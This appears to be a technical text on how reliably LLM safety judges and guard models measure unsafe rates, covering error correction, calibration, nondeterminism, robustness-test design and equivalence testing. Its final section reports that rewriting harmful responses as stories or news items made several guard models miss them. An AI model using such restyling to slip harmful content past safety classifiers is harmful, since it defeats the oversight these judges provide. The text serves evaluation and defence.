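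False positives do more damage when an attack makes repeated attempts. If a judge has a false positive rate $f$ and its errors are independent, the chance that it marks at least one of $K$ harmless responses as a successful attack is $1-(1-f)^K$. At $f = 5\%$, this is 40% after 10 attempts and over 99% after 100. Even a false positive rate of 0.01% gives a 63% chance over 10,000 attempts. Assuming independence is probably too pessimistic, because a judge's mistakes on one request tend to resemble each other. Still, a judge that is accurate enough for single responses may have far too many false positives to evaluate an attack that keeps the best of thousands.

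### Release limits

Suppose a developer will release a model only if its unsafe rate is below 20%. The model in the example has a true rate of exactly 20%, so it should fail. The judge measures 22% on the original responses, which fails the model, but 17.2% on the reworded ones, which passes it.

The limit applies to true behaviour, so a developer who uses an imperfect judge first has to translate it to the judge's scale. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert a true limit $L$ into

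$$L' = (1-c) + (s+c-1)L$$

which for the original judge turns 20% into 22%. They then subtract a safety margin, because both the measured rate and the judge's error rates come from finite samples. To keep the risk of passing a model that should fail at about 5%, the measured rate has to be below

$$L' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{L'(1-L')}{n} + \frac{L^2 s(1-s)}{n_u} + \frac{(1-L)^2 c(1-c)}{n_s}}$$

where $n$ is the number of judged responses and $n_u$ and $n_s$ are the numbers of human-labelled unsafe and safe responses used to estimate $s$ and $c$. With 1,000 judged responses and 100 labelled ones of each kind, the cutoff is 18.3%. A model then needs a true rate of about 15.6% to have an even chance of passing.

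The margin protects against unlucky samples but does little against a judge that has changed since the labelling. The reported rate for the reworded responses is 17.2%, below even the stricter cutoff, so the unsafe model still passes. With the new sensitivity, the translated limit itself would be 17.2%, and the model would fail again.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the error rates are known, the measurement model can also run backwards. Solving it for the true rate gives

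$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{m + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges. For the original responses, it gives $(0.22 - 0.05)/0.85 = 20\%$, which is the true rate.

For the reworded responses, the corrected rate depends on which error rates the evaluator uses. The new error rates give $(0.172 - 0.05)/0.61 = 20\%$. The old ones give $0.122/0.85$, or about 14.4%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 17.2%. Dividing by J restores the measured rate to its true scale, but it also magnifies the effect of any unrecognised drift in the judge.

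The division also widens the uncertainty. With the sample sizes above, the 95% margin of error is about 2.6 points for the raw 22% and about 5.2 points for the corrected 20%. More than half of the variance comes from the estimate of specificity, because most responses are safe. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing up the labelling effort gives a ratio here of about 2.5 safe responses to every unsafe one. Labelling 143 safe and 57 unsafe responses, instead of 100 of each, would cut the margin to about 4.9 points.

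A corrected rate can be negative if the judge flags fewer responses than its estimated false positive rate predicts. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment, truncates the corrected rate to between 0 and 1. It uses automatic checks to establish some violations and a judge for the rest. It treats the corrected rate only as a sensitivity analysis, and reports the uncorrected estimate and the automatically verified minimum as its main results.

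*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler adjustment, multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision, the share of its unsafe verdicts that are right. In the example, this gives $22\% \times 180/220 = 18\%$. The adjustment removes the 40 false alarms but doesn't add the 20 unsafe responses the judge missed.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another way to correct the rate is to measure the judge's net error directly. People label a small random sample, and the evaluator compares their labels with the judge's verdicts on the same items. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method, which gives valid confidence intervals without assuming anything about how the judge works.

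Suppose the judge flags 17.2% of 1,000 reworded responses as unsafe. People label another 250 and find 50 unsafe. The judge flags 33 of those 50 and 10 of the 200 safe ones, for a total of 43. It has undercounted by 7 in 250, or 2.8 percentage points, and adding that to 17.2% gives a corrected unsafe rate of 20%.

The labelled sample would also give 20% by itself, but with a margin of about 5 points. The judge's verdicts on the larger set can reduce that margin. A general version of the estimator, set out in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), lets the evaluator choose how much weight $\lambda$ to give them:

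$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{y}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(y_j - \lambda \hat{y}_j\right)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the judge's verdict, $y$ is the human label, $N$ is the number of judged responses without human labels, and $n$ is the number with them. Any fixed weight gives an unbiased estimate, even with a biased judge, because the second term removes, on average, whatever the first term adds. In the example, full weight reduces the margin only to 4.7 points, while the best weight, about 0.55, reduces it to 4.0. If the judge is useless, the best weight is zero and the estimate uses only the human labels.

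The method needs a labelled sample that resembles the responses under test. Lee and colleagues point out that it goes wrong if the labelled set has a different share of unsafe responses. With the original judge and a labelled set that is half unsafe, the judge undercounts by 2.5 points, and adding that to the measured 22% gives 24.5%. The Rogan-Gladen formula would still give 20%, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the mix. But both methods fail when the judge itself has changed and the evaluator keeps using its old verdicts:

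| Estimate (true rate 20%) | Original responses | Reworded responses |
|---|---|---|
| Raw measured rate | 22.0% | 17.2% |
| Rogan-Gladen, judge checked on original responses | 20.0% | 14.4% |
| Prediction-powered, judge checked on original responses | 20.0% | 15.2% |
| Either method, judge checked on reworded responses | – | 20.0% |

If a perturbation preserves the human labels, the evaluator can re-measure the judge's error rates without new labelling by applying the same change to the labelled responses and running the judge on them again. Responses from a different or compressed model are new text, so people have to label a new sample.

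Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when evaluators use the same judge error rates for different models. The judge, Mistral Large, marked answers to multiple-choice biology questions as right or wrong, and the true scores were known. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. The Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, which is too wide to be useful. A version of prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated the gap at 14.9 points.

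Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between the conditions before using the same error rates for both, and calls a small difference necessary but not sufficient. One reason is that J can stay the same while sensitivity and specificity change in opposite directions. If sensitivity fell from 0.90 to 0.86 and specificity rose from 0.95 to 0.99, J would still be 0.85, but the measured rate would fall from 22% to 18%. Evaluators should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately. These opposite changes occur when a judge's scores all move in the same direction past a fixed threshold.

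### Scores near the decision threshold

A judge's decision threshold turns each response's score into a verdict of safe or unsafe. When a perturbation moves the scores slightly, only the verdicts on responses that scored close to the threshold flip. If the threshold is 0.5 and every score falls by 0.05, the responses that scored between 0.50 and 0.55 change from unsafe to safe. A judge with 10 such responses in 1,000 would have a flip rate of 1%, and one with 120 would have a flip rate of 12%, even if both were equally accurate on the original text and their scores fell by the same amount.

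Even a score far from the threshold can cross it when a response is reworded. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) describes a guard model that gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98. The same model gave another refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", a score of 0.41, which counted as unsafe. Overall, though, labels flipped most often when scores were in the middle of the range.

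Distances on a probability scale can also mislead, because the scale compresses differences near 0 and 1. The log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, undo that compression. The fall from 0.98 to 0.41 is about 4.3 in log-odds, and an equal log-odds fall from 0.9999 would leave the score at 0.993. Two scores that both look almost certain can therefore end up far apart after the same change in log-odds.

### When a new threshold repairs a judge

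If a perturbation lowers every score by the same amount, lowering the threshold by that amount restores every verdict, but no threshold can separate safe from unsafe responses once a perturbation has mixed their scores together. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve distinguishes these cases because it plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves the judge along the curve, and the curve itself changes only if the judge ranks responses differently.

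AUROC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe response scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves AUROC unchanged. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which tests email classifiers, adds that such a rescaling can't separate tied items. A judge that gives hundreds of responses the same score leaves few thresholds to choose from, and one that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" leaves none.

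The running example can illustrate both kinds of damage if we assume that the log-odds scores of safe and unsafe responses follow bell curves of equal width, positioned to give the original judge its sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.95. The perturbation lowers either all the scores or only those of unsafe responses, in both cases enough to cut sensitivity to 0.66.

| Condition | Sensitivity | Specificity | Measured rate | AUROC |
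|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.95 | 22.0% | 0.98 |
| All scores lower, old threshold | 0.66 | 0.994 | 13.7% | 0.98 |
| All scores lower, new threshold | 0.90 | 0.95 | 22.0% | 0.98 |
| Only unsafe scores lower, old threshold | 0.66 | 0.95 | 17.2% | 0.93 |
| Only unsafe scores lower, new threshold | 0.90 | 0.78 | 35.5% | 0.93 |

If all scores fall by the same amount, lowering the threshold restores the judge's original accuracy. But if only the unsafe responses' scores fall, a threshold low enough to catch 90% of unsafe responses again also flags 22% of safe ones. The drop in the reported rate from 22% to 17.2% earlier in this section is an example of the second case, because sensitivity fell and specificity did not rise.

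Whether all scores fall or only those of unsafe text matters for monitoring, because evaluators often set thresholds using only harmless text, choosing one that gives an acceptable false positive rate. This procedure would detect and correct a fall in all scores, but it would miss a fall in the unsafe scores alone, because the false positive rate would look normal.

A threshold set on harmless text can also fail when the harmless text changes. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that curated prompts differ from what real users write, so a detector tuned on one may have a very different false positive rate on the other. Under ConformalGuard's bound, a guaranteed false positive rate of $\alpha$ weakens to $\alpha + \varepsilon$ when the distributions of harmless text at calibration and in use differ by a total variation distance of $\varepsilon$ (the largest difference in the probability they give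 to any event). With $\varepsilon = 0.03$, a 5% guarantee becomes 8%.

In practice, models can also rank cases well but give badly placed scores. The models in *CorrectGuard* (2026) estimate the probability that a guard model's verdict is correct. On datasets they had not trained on, they ranked correct verdicts above wrong ones well, but even the best combination's probabilities were off by about 20 points on average. Abbas and colleagues found the opposite problem in a very small model answering yes-or-no reading questions. Quantization cut its share of "Yes" answers from 58% to 19%. Shifting the scores back corrected that bias, but the model's AUROC had been only 0.517 before quantization, so its answers were close to guesses at any threshold.

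### Overconfident guard models

Evaluators could flag doubtful verdicts for human review if a guard model's scores showed how likely it was to be wrong. That requires calibration, which means that of all the verdicts given with 90% confidence, about 90% are correct. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets. They sorted verdicts into bins $B_k$ by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error,

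$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_k) - \text{average confidence}(B_k)\big|$$

If a model is 95% confident on average in every bin that it uses and right 80% of the time, its ECE is 15%.

Liu and colleagues regard an error above 10% as poor, and every model's average exceeded that. For classifying responses, average error ranged from 11.4% for a guard model called MD-Judge to 28.0% for the Llama version of the HarmBench classifier. That classifier's error was 15.1% on HarmBench's responses but 52.5% on WildGuard's test set. HarmBench's narrower definition of harm may explain part of the gap.

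The models were mostly too confident. On WildGuard's test prompts, the majority of verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence between 90% and 100%. With few scores near the threshold, small shifts flip fewer verdicts, but the scores also give a reviewer little help in finding likely mistakes. Even a model that classified prompts well could be poorly calibrated. On prompts from jailbreak attacks, WildGuard had an F1 score (a combined measure of sensitivity and precision) of 92.8% but an expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 34.9%.

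Calibration also varied with the model that wrote the text. When WildGuard classified responses to jailbreak attacks, its ECE was 9.2% on Qwen's and 37.3% on those from Koala, an older open model. A confidence of 95% therefore corresponded to different accuracy on different models' responses, and an evaluator comparing the two models couldn't safely use one set of error rates for both.

Liu and colleagues tried several repairs that need no retraining, including temperature scaling, which divides both labels' scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. A constant above 1 moves confidence towards 50% but never past it. This lowered the average ECE on responses for most models, but it doesn't change any verdict at a threshold of 0.5, so it can't prevent a flip there.

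Contextual calibration can change a guard model's verdicts. The method records the probability the model assigns to each label when the input is empty, then divides later probabilities by those values to cancel any built-in preference. WildGuard gave a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so for this model the method in effect lowers the threshold for "unsafe" from 50% to about 0.5%. WildGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench's harmful requests but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset. We would expect both changes if the adjusted model called almost everything unsafe.

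## How a judge robustness test is built

A robustness test supplies the data for the formulas above. The experimenter chooses a set of responses, runs the judge on the unaltered responses to measure its noise, and then alters them in controlled ways. After checking that each altered version has the intended label, the experimenter runs the judge on the altered versions and compares the verdicts. A mistake at any step can make the judge look more or less stable than it is.

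In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) describe open-source software from the research institute RAND that automates most of this procedure. Their experiment with it on four judges shows how such a test works and how easily a small one can mislead.

### Choosing the items

The test set needs enough safe and unsafe responses. If 300 responses include 30 unsafe ones, only those 30 can show whether the judge starts missing harm. An experimenter can include more unsafe responses than real traffic contains, as long as the report gives separate flip rates for safe and unsafe items. Covering several types of harm also helps, since a judge may handle one type well and another badly. Dev and colleagues spread their items across the categories of each benchmark they used.

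The experimenter should not use the judge's own verdicts to choose test items. Suppose a judge has a 90% chance of getting each item right on any run, and the experimenter keeps only the items it got right on the first run. On a second run with identical input, accuracy falls from 100% to 90%. If the second run uses reworded responses instead, the experimenter will blame the rewording for a drop that would have happened anyway.

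A judge's verdicts flip most easily on responses near the decision threshold, so testing those responses is a good way to find instability. But a flip rate measured only on borderline responses will be much higher than the rate across a whole evaluation.

### Rerunning the judge on unchanged input

The experimenter reruns the judge on identical input to measure the baseline flip rate, then subtracts it from the flip rate on altered input to get the excess flip rate. Both sets of runs should happen at about the same time, with the same model version and settings. If the original verdicts are months old, changes caused by an update to a hosted model could be mistaken for an effect of rewording.

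The most important setting is the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At temperature 1, a judge that gives "unsafe" a probability of 70% answers "unsafe" in 70% of runs, so two runs disagree 42% of the time. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, so in theory the same judge answers "unsafe" every time.

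Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found that the safety-evaluation tool aisev called its judge without setting a temperature, so the model provider's default of 1.0 applied. Aisev implements the Japanese AI Safety Institute's guides to safety evaluation and red-teaming, and was released as open source in September 2025 (Japan AISI, 2026). Over 20 identical runs, items near the pass/fail boundary had disagreement rates of up to about 50%. That is close to the maximum for a two-way verdict, since the item passes about as often as it fails.

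Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the flips but did not eliminate them. Tamba made 690 calls across two providers, three model tiers and five sampling configurations. Even when the settings allowed only the most probable token, 1 or 2 of 7 borderline items got different verdicts in different runs. One such item is enough to disprove the claim that greedy decoding guarantees repeatable verdicts, but seven items are far too few to estimate how common the problem is. Since all seven were borderline, the share in an ordinary evaluation is probably much lower.

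In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) reran 11 judges at temperature 0 on 2,303 pairs of responses, asking which response in each pair was safer. The share of votes that changed between runs ranged from 0% for Mistral 8x7b to 5.7% for GPT-4 Turbo. These are pairwise votes from older models, so the figures may not apply to current judges that label one response at a time.

The win rates calculated from those votes moved by less than 1 point because most of the changes cancelled out. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) reports a similar pattern in medical question answering. When a GPT-4.1 grader marked the same answers again on another day, some individual comparisons reversed, but the aggregate conclusions held. A single run may therefore be enough to calculate an overall rate on a large dataset, but a study of which verdicts flip needs more than one.

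### Why greedy decoding can still vary

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$. The 0.1 is lost in rounding, so the answer is 0, whereas doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A language model performs an enormous number of additions for every token, so a different order gives the candidate tokens slightly different scores.

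The order varies because servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the software splits up long sums differently depending on the batch size. The same batch would give the same result every time, but batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can neither see nor control. Running a language model normally involves no operations whose result depends on the order in which parallel processors finish their work, so Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that this unpredictable order causes the variation.

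Such small differences can change a token only if the top two candidates are almost tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared 32,640 token choices by a small Qwen model when it processed texts one at a time and in batches of 32. The most probable token changed in 62 cases, or 0.19%. In all 62, the top two scores had been within 0.05 of each other. For a judge choosing only between "safe" and "unsafe", a gap that small means probabilities of at most about 51% and 49%. Running each text alone a second time changed no tokens, which confirms that batching caused the changes.

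Judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict are more vulnerable, because a change in any token can alter everything after it. If each token had an independent 0.19% chance of changing, a 500-token explanation would have a 61% chance of at least one change. Many of those changes would not affect the verdict, but some would.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, found that results varied most in reasoning models. They ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. At bfloat16, a common 16-bit precision, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points on a small set of competition mathematics problems, compared with zero at 32-bit precision.

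The noise can also depend on the length of the input. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's experiments, batching changed the gap between the top two scores in more than half of the token choices when texts were 256 tokens long, but in none when they were 512. The lengths at which this happens depend on the model, software and hardware. A rewrite that makes responses longer could therefore also change the amount of noise, so a baseline measured on the originals might be wrong for the longer versions.

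Experimenters who run their own judge can remove most of this variation. Yuan and colleagues recommend 32-bit calculations for greedy decoding. Thinking Machines Lab released software that keeps the order of additions fixed whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how it was added to SGLang, a widely used program for serving models.

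Users of hosted judges have fewer options, and some can't set the temperature to 0. Tamba notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support a temperature setting, and *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) mentions that Kimi K2.6 rejects a temperature of 0. Repeated runs are the only way to measure how noisy these models' verdicts are.

### Altering the responses and checking their labels

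A test is easier to interpret if each altered version changes only one thing. RAND's harness has separate tests for layout, wording and length. The three layout tests add or remove blank lines, insert extra spaces within lines, and indent lines. Another test paraphrases the response, and two more lengthen or shorten it. A language model writes the new versions, and Dev and colleagues used GPT-4o mini for most.

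Some of these changes are more likely than others to preserve the correct label. Extra spaces can't make an answer more dangerous, but a longer version might be, because the harness prompts for additional explanation, which could add usable detail to an answer about building a weapon. A shorter version might omit the one step that made the original harmful.

Researchers have to check the labels of the altered responses. If 5% of the paraphrases of unsafe responses had actually become safe, a perfect judge would show a flip rate of 5% on them, and nobody could tell from the verdicts alone that the paraphrases had caused the flips. Dev and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to check that each new version had its intended label. When Gemini returned safety errors, they used GPT-4o mini instead, which had written the versions it was checking.

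A model that checks labels is itself a safety judge and makes its own errors. If the checker and the judge under test both mistake harmful text in a certain style for harmless text, the checker will reject unsafe responses in that style as wrongly labelled. The test then loses the responses that would have exposed the judge's mistake.

Human review avoids this problem, and Eiras and colleagues had people check their restyling. RAND's harness lets reviewers accept, edit or reject each new version. On three benchmarks, reviewers accepted all the altered responses without edits. On the fourth, AgentHarm, the harness edits transcripts of agents at work, and reviewers had to modify 14 of the 16 transcripts that were supposed to contain a violation. Dev and colleagues attribute this mainly to the safety guardrails of GPT-4o, the model that edited the transcripts. Tests of safety judges are prone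 to this difficulty because they need convincing unsafe text, which many models refuse to write.

If there are too many versions to review, people can check a random sample. If they find no wrong labels in a sample of 100, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of all the labels are wrong.

### Adding changes that should reverse the verdict

A test also needs versions with a different correct label, to catch a judge that never changes its verdict. RAND's label-flip test rewrites a response to reverse its correct label while keeping its topic and structure roughly the same.

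For agents, the harness edits a transcript either to introduce a violation or to bring the agent's behaviour into line with the rules. One model plans the edits, another makes them message by message, and a third keeps a running summary so that later edits fit the earlier ones. Introducing violations tests for false negatives, where the judge misses the violation, and correcting the behaviour tests for false positives, where the judge still flags the transcript.

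### What RAND's harness found

Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges on four benchmarks, three of which concern safety. FORTRESS covers misuse that threatens national security or public safety, HarmBench covers harmful content more broadly, and AgentHarm covers harmful tasks that an agent carries out in several steps. The fourth, PERSUADE, consists of school pupils' essays, which the judges scored from 1 to 6.

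The harness scores a judge by how often its answer matches the intended label. The table gives the four judges' average score for each type of test.

| Test | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical reruns | 83.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |
| Layout changes (average of three) | 78.3% | 55.6% | 42.5% |
| Paraphrase | 57.5% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Longer version | 65.0% | 76.7% | 42.5% |
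| Shorter version | 72.5% | about 72% | 47.5% |
| Reversed label | 50.0% | 63.3% | not tested |

Dev and colleagues don't list a result for shorter versions on HarmBench, but the judges' overall averages imply about 72%.

These scores measure accuracy, not stability. To find the effect of paraphrasing, we would need the judges' scores on the originals, which Dev and colleagues don't report. The closest substitute is their scores on identical reruns, which were also low. On HarmBench, the judges did slightly better on paraphrases than on identical reruns, so the 28% failure rate on paraphrases isn't evidence that paraphrasing made them less accurate.

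Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout disrupt judges more than paraphrasing does. Layout scores were 16 to 18 points lower than paraphrase scores on HarmBench and PERSUADE, but 21 points higher on FORTRESS. They acknowledge this exception when they present the results but leave it out of their general conclusion.

They also suggest that natural human errors such as typing mistakes are more likely to disrupt judges than changes in meaning. The experiment didn't test this, because the layout changes introduced no typing mistakes and the paraphrases were meant to keep the meaning the same. The reversed-label test did change the meaning, and the judges were right only half of the time on FORTRESS in that test. That is no better than guessing between two labels, so it is hard to accept the description of the judges as robust on this benchmark.

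On AgentHarm, Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4.5 because Sonnet's scores often contradicted its own written reasoning. That is a reliability failure in itself, and the replacement keeps it out of the published scores. Each judge read 16 transcripts with an added violation and 16 corrected ones:

| Judge | Correct on transcripts with a violation | Correct on corrected transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 15 of 16 (93.75%) |
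| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 15 of 16 (93.75%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 12 of 16 (75%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 of 16 (68.75%) | 15 of 16 (93.75%) |

Opus appears to miss violations and Gemini appears to raise false alarms, but each difference is only three transcripts. The 95% confidence interval for Opus's 68.75% is 41% to 89%. Even if Opus missed every violation that GPT-4o missed plus three more, McNemar's mid-p test would give a p-value of 0.125.

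The other benchmarks were no larger. Dev and colleagues report ten items each for FORTRESS, HarmBench and PERSUADE, although HarmBench scores such as 53.33% and 93.33% are impossible with ten items and fit 15. Four judges reading the same ten responses don't give 40 independent observations, because one badly written paraphrase could lower every judge's score by 10 percentage points.

Llama 4 Maverick had the highest average on FORTRESS (79%) and HarmBench (74%) and tied for the highest on AgentHarm, at about a twentieth of Claude's cost per point of accuracy. That makes it a reasonable candidate for a larger test, but the samples are too small to establish that it is the most reliable judge. The conference abstract of *Judge Reliability Harness* describes the experiments as preliminary and claims only that superficial changes can cause failures.

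### How many items a test needs

A test with no flips at all can still be weak evidence of stability. If the true flip rate is $F$, the chance of seeing no flips in $n$ independent items is $(1-F)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving gives the highest flip rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence:

$$F_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For large samples this is close to $3/n$.

| Items tested | Highest flip rate compatible with no flips | Chance of seeing no flips if the true rate is 5% |
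|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 60% |
| 16 | 17% | 44% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 21% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | less than 0.001% |

A judge that changes a quarter of its verdicts when inputs are altered could pass a ten-item test with no flips. For the flip rate on unsafe responses, only the unsafe responses count towards the sample size. If 300 responses include 30 unsafe ones and no verdicts flip, the overall flip rate is below about 1%, but the judge could still be changing its verdict on up to 9.5% of unsafe responses.

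Testing a judge with a noisy baseline takes far more items. For example, if 3% of verdicts flip between identical runs and 5% flip after a rewording, an experimenter would need roughly 1,500 items to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This estimate treats the two rates as independent.

### Why a non-significant difference doesn't prove stability

On a small test set, almost any judge would get a p-value above 0.05 on McNemar's test, so that result doesn't show that a judge is robust, though researchers sometimes conclude that it does. If a rewording turns 3 of 10 verdicts from unsafe to safe, the measured unsafe rate falls by 30 points, but the mid-p value is 0.125. With ten items, even the mid-p version of the test can't detect a shift of less than 50 points, because it needs at least five flips in the same direction. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes this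 point about claims that compression leaves a model's accuracy intact, noting that "with a small enough evaluation, nothing is detectable".

In an equivalence test, the experimenter first chooses a margin $\delta$, the largest shift that would not matter in practice. The test then assumes that the true shift is at least $\delta$ in either direction, rather than zero, and checks whether the data reject that assumption. The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST), one to rule out a fall of $\delta$ or more and the other to rule out a rise of $\delta$ or more.

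For paired verdicts there is a simple way to carry out both tests at the 5% level. If $d$ is the change in the unsafe rate, $F$ is the flip rate and $n$ is the number of responses, the experimenter calculates the 90% confidence interval

$$d \pm 1.645\sqrt{\frac{F - d^2}{n}}$$

If the whole interval lies between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$, the two unsafe rates are equivalent within that margin. The formula is an approximation and needs a reasonable number of flips. If there are no flips, it gives an interval of zero width, and the bound in the previous table applies instead.

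*Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026), which examines automatic metrics for peer reviews, combines a test for a difference with a test for equivalence. There are four possible results, shown here for safety verdicts with a margin of 5 points:

| Responses | Unsafe → safe | Safe → unsafe | Change in unsafe rate (90% interval) | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
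| 1,000 | 25 | 25 | 0 (−1.2 to +1.2) | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 40 | 10 | −3 (−4.2 to −1.8) | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 | 90 | 10 | −8 (−9.6 to −6.4) | Yes | No |
| 100 | 4 | 1 | −3 (−6.6 to +0.6) | No | No |

The second judge has a real drift towards "safe", but it is smaller than the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares models' scores on English and Korean puzzles, gives actual examples of such small differences. McNemar's test found differences between the languages for four models, but none was larger than 4.8 points, and the margin was 10.

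A difference test alone would misreport the last row as stable, when the result is inconclusive and only more data can settle it. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of mathematics tutoring by language models, reports a comparison of this kind with 530 dialogues in each condition. The success rates differed by 2.1 points, with a 90% interval from −2.0 to +6.2. That interval includes zero but extends beyond a 5-point margin. Only 3 of the study's 15 comparisons showed equivalence within 5 points, while all 15 did within 10.

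The result depends heavily on the margin, so the experimenter should choose it before seeing the data and for a practical reason. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because human raters typically differ by more than that. For a safety judge, the release limit is a natural guide. If a model's measured unsafe rate is 17% and the limit is 20%, a shift of 3 percentage points could change the decision, so the margin should be smaller than that.

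*Judging a Review by its Cover* instead sets the margin at 0.2 standard deviations of the paired differences. Applied to safety verdicts, this rule would allow less stable judges a wider margin. If flips in both directions are equally common, a flip rate of 5% gives a margin of 4.5 points, and a flip rate of 20% gives 8.9 points.

Narrow margins also require large samples. Suppose 5% of verdicts flip, equally in both directions, so the true shift is zero. For an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence, a test needs about 170 responses for a margin of 5 points, 1,070 for 2 points and 4,300 for 1 point.

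An equivalence test on the unsafe rate can't detect verdict flips that cancel out. To claim that individual verdicts are stable, the experimenter needs a separate limit on the flip rate among responses first called unsafe. With 25 flips in 100 such responses, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the flip rate is about 33%.

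## Experiments that reword, reformat or translate the response

In a small experiment, some guard models missed harmful content when it was rewritten as a story, although people who relabelled the altered responses still recognised it as harmful. Other researchers have paraphrased responses, added apologies to them or translated them, mostly without collecting new human labels. Their results are harder to interpret because a changed verdict could reflect a judge's mistake or a real change in the response.

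### Harmful responses retold as stories

For their restyling experiment, Eiras and colleagues took the 50 unsafe and 50 safe responses from their test of the HarmBench classifier and rewrote each one as a bulleted list, a news item and a story. Each original label was the majority vote of three annotators. New human labels, made without access to the original ones, matched them for all the lists and stories and for 99% of the news items.

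The table gives the number of unsafe responses that each guard model missed, followed by the number of safe responses that it wrongly flagged.

| Guard model | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 / 11 | 7 / 8 | 12 / 10 | 18 / 7 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 25 / 5 | 24 / 5 | 26 / 4 | 35 / 2 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2 / 6 | 1 / 6 | 2 / 8 | 1 / 9 |
| WildGuard | 1 / 6 | 1 / 5 | 1 / 5 | 6 / 3 |

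Storytelling raised the HarmBench classifier's false negative rate from 0.12 to 0.36. This rise of 0.24 was the largest in the experiment and equals 12 of the 50 unsafe responses. ShieldGemma's rate rose from 0.50 to 0.70, while Llama Guard's hardly changed. WildGuard's rate rose from 0.02 to 0.12. The paper's table gives this rise as 0.10, but its text gives 0.12. The table is probably right, and the text seems to quote the final rate instead of the rise.

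The HarmBench result is unlikely to be due to chance. Eiras and colleagues don't publish the paired verdicts, but in the least favourable case, the classifier caught the story versions of all 6 responses it had missed before and missed the story versions of 18 it had caught. McNemar's mid-p value would then still be about 0.015. WildGuard's change is less certain, with a mid-p value of 0.07 if it caught the story version of the one response it had missed before, and 0.03 if it didn't.

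The three models that missed more harmful stories also raised fewer false alarms on harmless ones, so their scores probably moved towards "safe" for both kinds of text. Under the bell-curve assumption from the earlier threshold example, ShieldGemma's AUROC would fall only from 0.82 to 0.81, and a lower threshold for stories would restore most of its lost accuracy. The HarmBench classifier's AUROC would fall from 0.92 to 0.85, and changing the threshold can't reverse that loss. These estimates are rough because they are based on 50 responses of each kind.

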